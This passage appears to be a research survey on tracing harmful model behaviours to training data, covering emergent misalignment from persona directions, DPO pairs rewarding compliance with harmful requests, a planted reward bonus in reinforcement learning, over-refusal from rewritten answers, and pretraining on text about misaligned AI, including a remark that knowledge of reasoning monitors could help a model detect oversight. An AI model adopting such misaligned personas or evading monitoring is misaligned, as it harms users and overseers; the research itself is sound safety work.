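According to a leading explanation, a model learns many personas from its original training text, and fine-tuning on harmful data strengthens a malicious one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this on four models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They looked for directions in a model's activations that became stronger after fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They then added single directions to models that had not trained on such data. Adding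 one direction, associated with requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data.

If a direction can control a behavior, it can also serve as the target for attribution. *Concept Influence* does this with a direction v that represents a trait such as "evil". Let a be the activations on a test response. The product v·a measures how strongly the trait is present, and its gradient replaces the gradient of the response's loss:

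score of i = −(gradient of v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

The minus sign makes the score positive when more weight on example i would strengthen the trait. The gradient of v·a includes only how the parameters change a along the direction v, whereas the gradient of a response's loss includes a term for every word the model has to predict. Sharing words with the response therefore raises an example's score less when the score uses v·a. Shared wording can still have some effect because the gradient of v·a also depends on the test response.

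In one example from the paper, a response about violent revenge also mentions identity verification, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced it to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and dining. Concept Influence traced it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all from the harmful part of the training data.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school math problems. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or the bottom, and trained again. A language model then graded the models' responses for evil and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

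Concept Influence ranked examples better than ordinary influence functions did for both traits on all four datasets. In the insecure code dataset, the benign half of the data masked most of the effect of the other half. Training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the highest-ranked examples gave about 10.

The paper also derives two shortcuts. If H is the identity and the links between the parameters and the activations are ignored, the score depends only on v and on how the training response would change the activations. The projection difference estimates that change by comparing the training response with the response the model would give by itself:

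projection difference = v·(activations on the training response − activations on the model's own response)

The vector filter scores a training response without comparing it to the model's own response to the same prompt. Suppose a training response measures 3 along the evil direction. If the model's own response measures 0.5, the projection difference is 2.5. If its own response also measures 3, the model already behaves this way and has little to learn, and the projection difference is 0. The vector filter gives 3 in both cases.

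Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The two faster methods worked well when the harmful data resembled the behavior, as extreme opinions resemble evil responses. They were less reliable for the wrong math answers, which are mislabeled in the ordinary sense but don't resemble evil responses. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on these examples.

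The vector filter also did best on real data from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. Both evil scores are very low on a scale of 100, so this is weaker evidence than the results on the planted data.

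### Preference pairs that reward compliance

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a harmful behavior in OLMo 2 7B that no one had planted. The developers of this open model published versions from before and after DPO training. Both versions refused a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "no more than 50 words", the pre-DPO version still refused, but the post-DPO version complied in 95% of attempts.

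The researchers collected 150 harmful requests with such instructions attached. For each request, they subtracted the average activations on the earlier version's refusal from those on the later version's harmful answer. They then averaged these differences to get a single direction, the probe. For each training pair, they likewise subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the accepted one. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its difference and the probe, so it is high when the pair rewards the same change the model underwent.

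The researchers retrained the model after different changes to the 378,000 training pairs and measured harmful answers to 120 requests from real users. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe scored highest reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing pairs ranked by a language model's toxicity scores or by LESS. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring all the data cost about $30 with the finished probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model.

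In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The researchers suggest that many such pairs are mislabeled. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. But a swapped pair teaches the model to refuse whether or not its original label was wrong, so the reduction doesn't prove that the labels were errors. In one of the top five pairs, the user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and whether the model should write it depends on the developer's policy.

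The suspect pairs also shared a source. Twenty language models had written the responses, and another model had chosen the accepted ones. Leaving out every pair with a response from any of the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

The probe depends on a narrow behavior that some pairs clearly reward. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that filtering out up to 60,000 examples using this kind of attribution only weakly affected sycophancy.

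### Bad advice with unequal effects

In the tests on mixed datasets, a method can do well by telling harmful examples from benign ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues published in September 2026, removes this advantage. Its three training sets, on careers, cars and education, each contain 5,900 examples, all wrong or unsafe advice. If only harmfulness mattered, it should make little difference which fifth of the examples a developer removes.

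The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on each set, asked it 44 questions and collected ten responses to each. A language model scored the responses for alignment from 0 to 9, and those below 3 counted as misaligned. To find the responsible examples, the researchers built a target that cancels out fluency. For each question,

target = sum over responses of (score − average score for the question) × gradient of the response

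If every response's gradient contains the same part c for fluent English, c drops out because the differences from the average add up to zero. The target then contains only what distinguishes aligned responses from misaligned ones. IF-Guide's subtraction of influence on harmless text works similarly.

The table shows the share of misaligned responses after training on career advice with a fifth of the examples removed. The researchers trained 12 models for each removal. They ranked the examples by harmfulness using probabilities from WildGuard, a moderation classifier.

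| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the least influential fifth of the training examples made the model more misaligned, even though every example removed was bad advice. These examples apparently weakened the effect of the others. A model trained only on them still becomes misaligned, but less so than one trained on a typical sample.

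The scores also distinguished examples in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers trained separate models on each tenth of the data, misalignment generally rose with influence, from about 20 points below the random baseline for the least influential tenth to about 20 points above it for the most influential. Training loss and example length predicted almost nothing, so a simple difficulty score would have been of little use here.

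Some of the difference comes from how well the model learned to give bad advice. After training on the least influential fifth of the data, it gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the data. An example may therefore be influential because it teaches the narrow task effectively, which then leads to broad misalignment.

### Harmful content and harmful effects

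Paulo and colleagues also trained a model on half good and half bad advice. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence. But removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the 20% that WildGuard ranked as most harmful. The examples selected by WildGuard were all bad advice, while about 4% of those selected by influence were good advice.

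The difference in misalignment was small, but the detection scores would have predicted the opposite result. Detection measures whether an example's content is harmful, while retraining measures the example's effect on the model. The two properties overlap in a dataset that mixes good and bad advice, where most good advice has little harmful effect. Within the bad advice, the harmfulness of an example only weakly predicts its effect. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that correcting the wrong labels that were easiest to detect often left accuracy unchanged.

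The most influential examples tend to be absurd. One tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. Another tells someone with a gap in their career to claim they had been working undercover for an intelligence agency. Many of the least influential examples are merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influence correlated moderately with a language model's ratings of how wrong and overconfident each example was. But selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did, and Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation for what else makes an example influential.

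Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmful web documents had almost no harmful effect. They searched a million documents for those that most strongly activated the directions behind emergent misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The researchers selected 1,000 documents, added a matching prompt to each, and fine-tuned models on the result. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and 32% of the answers in the run with that rate were incoherent.

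A language model then wrote new prompts and responses based on the same documents. After training on these, up to 10.4% of the answers were misaligned, and fewer than 10% were incoherent. Prompts and responses based on random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers, so the content mattered, but only in the right form. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing made the difference. Either way, form is sometimes part of what makes an example harmful, and an attribution method that cancels out everything related to form could miss this.

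### Different models, different rankings

A score for harmful content should be the same for every model, but a score for an example's effect can differ between models. Paulo and colleagues compared ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families with OLMo. All became misaligned when trained on the same data, but the rankings of the examples differed between models. The correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for the advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance differences between runs explain only part of the disagreement.

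The differences also showed up after retraining. Removing examples from OLMo's training data based on another model's scores generally changed OLMo's misalignment less than using its own scores did. The best source of scores for a given model was not always a related model. A developer who wants to reduce emergent misalignment in one model should therefore compute the scores on that model.

In IF-Guide, by contrast, Coalson and colleagues selected toxic tokens with one model and trained another, and the average highest toxicity changed by at most 0.044 compared with using the same model for both. The smallest model selected tokens about as well as the largest, and using it, together with batching and lower-precision arithmetic, cut the time to score a billion tokens from 145 hours to 7.5. Toxic language may transfer better because much of it is specific words, which models of any size learn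 to associate with toxic text. Emergent misalignment depends more on how each model generalizes from its training data.

### When the model generates its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own responses and the rewards they earn, so an attribution method must find which of those responses caused a behavior. *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, published by independent researcher Amit Nautiyal in October 2026, tests this with a behavior whose cause is known. Early in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model sometimes received a bonus for writing the made-up word QZXBT. It learned to write QZXBT whenever a prompt contained another made-up word.

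In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal checked that the rewarded responses were the cause by removing them and retraining the model. In three runs, the share of test prompts that triggered the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

Gradient methods had a precision of about 0.38 to 0.42 in finding the responsible responses, more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking training steps by the length of their gradient, without any information about the behavior, gave a precision of 0.39 to 0.42. This is because the training algorithm compares each response with others to the same prompt, and if all of them earn the same reward, they contribute no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps that contained rewarded responses tended to have longer gradients. Among the early steps in which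 the model learned anything, no method did noticeably better than chance.

Difficulty scores have a similar problem, because they use the length of a gradient but ignore its direction. Part of the problem was unavoidable here, because all the responses in a step shared one gradient. Nautiyal therefore also computed a gradient for each response, but fluency confounded them. By that stage, the model wrote the made-up word in most responses, so a response without it had a low probability. In one test, a response's average log-probability identified the responses containing the word with an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.669 for the direction of the gradient. After controlling for fluency, the results changed from run to run.

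Scoring tokens was more promising, as it was in IF-Guide. The gradient for the made-up word alone had cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with the target in the three runs. This worked only when Nautiyal built the target from responses in which the word occurred naturally. When he placed the word at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The test used a single made-up word, so it doesn't show whether token scores would work for a behavior like sycophancy, which can be spread across a whole response.

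In reinforcement learning, removing a response from training also changes the later training data, because the model then writes different responses and trains on those. A 2025 method for online reinforcement learning measured influence only within one round of training. *RL-IF* (October 2026) estimates the effect of leaving out a response over several rounds. It splits this into an optimization effect, from the change in the model's parameters, and a sampling effect, from the change in the data the model later generates.

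### How far the methods agree

The choice of attribution method can matter as much as the choice of model. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026). Four use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use text embeddings from a separate model, and three count shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and used every method to rank 1,000 training documents for each fine-tuned model.

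Methods agreed moderately when they used the same kind of information and little otherwise. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The pattern was similar across all seven models, which suggests that the methods measure different things. Kowal and colleagues saw the same division on their misalignment datasets, where Concept Influence and its two shortcuts mostly agreed better with one another than the shortcuts did with ordinary influence functions.

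Schoenegger and Roth also ran an easier test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between those based on embeddings and those based on shared words. The test is lenient because it fits a separate predictor for each test case. That predictor can learn to reverse a ranking, so two methods could pass the test while preferring opposite examples.

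The researchers then looked at which documents each method rated as similar. Counting shared words often matched documents because they used the same prompt template. The other kinds of methods matched documents with similar structure or behavior, even when the topics were unrelated. For instance, they sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. A developer tracing an unwanted refusal could therefore find examples about knowledge cutoffs near the top of the list, and would have to retrain the model without them to learn whether they had any effect.

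## What happens when the flagged data is removed, rewritten or kept

A developer with a ranking of suspect training examples can delete the top ones, change their answers, or keep them and correct the model later. Even if the ranking is correct, deleting the examples may not change the model's behavior, because the remaining data may produce the same behavior or the model may have had it before this stage of training. To find out whether a change worked, the developer has to retrain the model, measure the behavior again, and compare the result with that of making the same change to random examples.

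### Removing data from a known bad source

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tested deletion in a case where they knew which data was bad. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. The model's responses to eight general questions were misaligned 18.7% of the time. They then ranked the documents with several methods, removed the top 6,000 in each ranking and retrained.

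The probe is a direction in the model's activations that separates responses written to show the behavior from those written to show its opposite. The activation method compares how fine-tuning changes the activations on a document with how it changes them on the test questions. The judge is a language model that rates each document against a description of the behavior.

| How the 6,000 documents were chosen | Finance documents left | Misaligned responses |
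|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| True source | 0 | 0% |

With 100 responses to each question, the gap between influence functions and random removal is only about one standard error. Finding more of the bad documents again did not guarantee a larger effect. Influence functions left fewer finance documents than the activation method did, but the model ended up twice as misaligned.

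The judge's success seems to conflict with *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, where removing examples by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing them by a harmfulness classifier. At least three differences in design could explain this:

- **How much was removed.** Rosser and Lee removed exactly as many documents as were bad, so a perfect reader of content could leave a clean dataset. The other study removed a fifth of a half-bad dataset. Even a perfect classifier would then leave 30 bad examples in every 80. When its researchers instead trained only on the fifth that either method ranked safest, the model did not become misaligned.
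- **The target for influence.** The other study used a target that cancels out fluency. Rosser and Lee describe only a set of target queries, so their scores may have picked up features unrelated to misalignment.
- **The content rating.** Their judge scored each document against a description of the behavior. The classifier's probabilities came from a general moderation model that nobody had calibrated for ranking one piece of bad advice above another.

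Training on less data does not reliably make a model safer. Random deletion lowered misalignment by about 5 points in Rosser and Lee's test, but training on a random 5% of the bad career advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) also tested random deletion, on 1,000 real chat conversations that had passed content moderation, and found that dropping half of them led to more misalignment than no filtering on three of four models. The best filter was a language model given signals from a forecast of the misalignment the data might cause. Training on the data it kept added the least misalignment on all four models, although a classifier without those signals tied with it on one.

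Targeted deletion has also worked on data that nobody had tampered with. In the preference data that Goodfire studied, removing the highest-scoring pairs cut harmful answers by more than half. Math and instruction-following scores did not fall, and the model did not refuse more harmless requests. The harmful behavior had first appeared during preference training.

### Broad behaviors that deletion barely changes

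In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee studied the general habits of a chat assistant. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on math, code, instructions and reasoning. They then fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the OLMo developers' data.

They tracked seven behaviors:

- using bold type
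- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of documents that each method ranked highest, and retrained.

When 10% of the documents were removed, refusal was the only behavior for which any method reliably beat random removal. At 25%, most of the behaviors still changed little. Fifty documents, about 0.2% of the total, contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 2,500 documents did not make the model use such wording any less. When the researchers kept removing documents that the judge linked to presenting both sides, the behavior declined no faster than under random removal.

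Removing the documents that the probe linked to ethical frameworks greatly reduced that behavior, but this result is misleading because the retrained model had hardly become an assistant. It scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior too.

Editing the documents did not work any better. After the researchers stripped the bold markers from the training documents and retrained the model, it used bold in as many answers as before.

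The researchers also fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviors still appeared, including the liberal lean and presenting both sides. The tendencies to use bold type and validate feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. When the researchers mixed the coding data with the quarter of documents most closely linked to refusal, refusal returned. This is good evidence that those documents cause it.

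### Behavior taught and behavior elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Every document may contribute a little to the behavior, so that no small group matters much. Or the model may already have had the behavior as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning data brings out. In both cases, deleting a well-chosen 10% of the data has about the same effect as deleting a random 10%, so the removal experiments alone cannot distinguish between the explanations.

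Other tests support the second explanation for most of the behaviors. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", all the behaviors except refusal moved toward the fine-tuned model's level, and some reached it. When they cut off a fully trained model's response just before the behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model continue it, the mid-trained model usually produced the behavior. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, which fine-tuning had apparently taught.

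Whether a behavior was taught or elicited does not fully predict whether deleting data can remove it. Refusal and validating feelings were both taught, but only refusal could be filtered out. The researchers repeated part of the experiment starting from an earlier version of OLMo that had not been through mid-training, and trained it four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected.

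The small training setup limits how far these results generalize. The researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left out documents longer than 8,192 tokens. Their fine-tuned model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model, so the behavior measurements may partly reflect the ability to stay in that role. Training on a hundred times as much data could also teach habits that this sample only elicits, and those habits might be easier to remove by filtering the data.

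Another weakness is that the judge's instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signals, such as deference to the user. Those signals are obviously related to validating feelings but have little to do with bold type.

### Rewriting the answers

A deletion can only take away what an example currently teaches, whereas a new answer can teach something else. Let s_old be the influence of an example on some behavior, positive if more weight on the example strengthens the behavior. Let s_new be the influence it would have with a different answer. In a dataset of n examples, the first-order effects on the behavior are

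deleting the example: −s_old ÷ n

doubling its weight: +s_old ÷ n

rewriting its answer: (s_new − s_old) ÷ n

Suppose two examples have influences of +0.3 and −0.3, and rewriting the answer in either one would raise its influence to +2. If we leave out the division by n, deleting the first changes the behavior by −0.3, and deleting the second changes it by +0.3. Rewriting them changes it by +1.7 and +2.3, respectively. Both rewrites strengthen the behavior, even though the examples come from opposite ends of the ranking.

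Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared how these changes affect abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 suitable refusals, then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples. They deleted each group, doubled its weight or rewrote its answers, and retrained the model after each change with the data in the same order.

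Deleting or doubling the flagged examples had weak effects that varied across four models and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using larger groups or different weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers increased abstention when the new answers declined to respond and reduced it when they agreed to comply. These changes grew with the number of examples rewritten.

The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced the selected answers with refusals.

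| Model | No change | Random examples | Highest influence | Lowest influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The lowest-scoring examples were expected to weaken abstention, yet rewriting them worked better than rewriting the highest-scoring ones on three of the four models. Questions at both ends of the ranking tended to be hard or impossible to answer. One of the highest-scoring examples asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original answer is a refusal. One of the lowest-scoring asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original answer is a confident comparison.

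The ranking therefore finds prompts where a new answer will have a large effect on abstention. It does not show that the original answers caused the model's behavior, and the deletion results give little reason to think they did. When the aim was to increase abstention, choosing examples by the size of their influence alone worked about as well as also considering its sign on OLMo2-1B, the model used to compare selection methods.

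In Luo and colleagues' test, influence beat the other selection methods, including loss, gradient length and a probe for unanswerable questions. Many of the examples the probe chose already had answers that declined the question, so rewriting them as refusals changed little. Luo and colleagues did not compare influence with a language model that reads the prompts, which would be a natural comparison because that method succeeded in Rosser and Lee's test.

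The rankings also transferred between models. For the other three models, rewriting examples chosen with OLMo2-1B still worked much better than rewriting random ones. This can be consistent with the finding that the most influential bad advice differs between models, because recognizing a relevant prompt is easier than predicting the effect of its current answer.

The researchers inserted a stock refusal whether or not the question had an answer, unlike the label repair discussed earlier, which tries to restore the correct answer. Some rewritten examples may therefore be mislabeled. The models began to abstain too often. On OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the researchers rewrote the lowest-scoring examples, although overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The gains were largest for the kinds of question used as the target. For questions that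 left out necessary context, rewriting the chosen examples often worked less well than rewriting random ones.

The same contrast appeared when the target behavior was refusing harmful requests. Rewriting the answers of the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised OLMo2-7B's safety score on one benchmark of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, and rewriting them as compliance lowered it to 0.33. Deleting or doubling the same examples left the score at about 0.78. But rewriting them as refusals also halved the model's score on a test of excessive caution, from 0.52 to 0.25, while rewriting random examples barely changed it. Luo and colleagues conclude that the method needs refinement before developers use it for safety, and that it suits behaviors for which the desired answer is obvious.

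### Keeping toxic text in pretraining

Some harmful data may be worth keeping because later training can use what the model learned from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The forum's share ranged from 0 to 25%.

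They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. Steering shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxic text as it generates text. The table gives toxicity on prompts from the ToxiGen benchmark, from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
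|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Including the toxic data improved the result of supervised fine-tuning by less than 2 points and that of weak steering by 20, with almost no increase in loss from the steering. Strong steering reduced toxicity the most but damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's.

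The benefit stopped growing at about 10% 4chan text. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the model trained on clean text. With DPO, toxicity was lowest at 15% on this benchmark and at 10% on another, and it was higher at 20% on both. Li and colleagues expect the best share to vary and advise developers to find it by experiment.

In their explanation, a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for an unrelated concept, shifting the activations by 10 units along the first also shifts them by 8 units along the second. With a cosine of 0.4, the second shift is only 4 units. In a tiny artificial network, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the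 concept's share of the data grew.

The evidence for this mechanism in the language models is weaker. Classifiers that detect toxicity from single attention heads, small components of the network, were only about one percentage point more accurate when the model had been trained on 4chan. But that model had more heads from which classifiers could detect toxicity with high accuracy, and steering relies on those heads.

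### Text about misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied a different kind of suspect data: text about AI systems, much of which describes them misbehaving. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, varying how they treated this text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had generated training documents about AI systems in similar situations for some of the scenarios but not for the others.

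| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the existing text helped, but adding documents that describe aligned behavior, equal to about 1% of the training data, helped much more. These documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about such choices lacks the information to make them well.

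All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI had chosen misaligned actions more often than the unfiltered model before this stage, but did so less often afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as in the 4chan experiments, early exposure may have made the behavior easier to correct.

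When the misalignment documents appeared only near the end of pretraining, misaligned choices rose to between 67% and 74%, and some of the increase lasted through the later training. The same kind of document can therefore leave a model better or worse than the unfiltered one, depending on when in training the document appears. An importance score computed at one stage would not show this reversal.

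The choices in these tests are hypothetical, and the models are far smaller than the leading ones. The researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per dataset. Adding the aligned documents also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### The case for filtering

Filtering still has clear advantages in some situations, because keeping toxic data helps only if the later correction stays in place. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text without erasing it, and that further fine-tuning can undo safety training. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the steering, and without it the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one. Deliberate attacks succeeded against both untreated models at least 80% of the time. Strong steering lowered this to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean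 one.

Some text is dangerous because of the knowledge it contains. For example, Tice and colleagues note that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. They also cite earlier work in which careful filtering left models ignorant of chosen technical topics. Steering a model's tone does not remove such knowledge.

Filtering can also be combined with adding good examples. In models that received the aligned documents throughout pretraining, misaligned choices fell from 9% to 4% when the researchers also filtered out the existing text about AI. When they added the documents only in a short final stage, the unfiltered model did slightly better. Another compromise between deleting and keeping is to leave toxic tokens in the text but penalize them, as IF-Guide does.

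Deletion remains the simplest remedy for narrow fine-tuning data from an identifiable bad source. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment in models later trained on narrow harmful data. In Rosser and Lee's test, removing that kind of data eliminated the problem.
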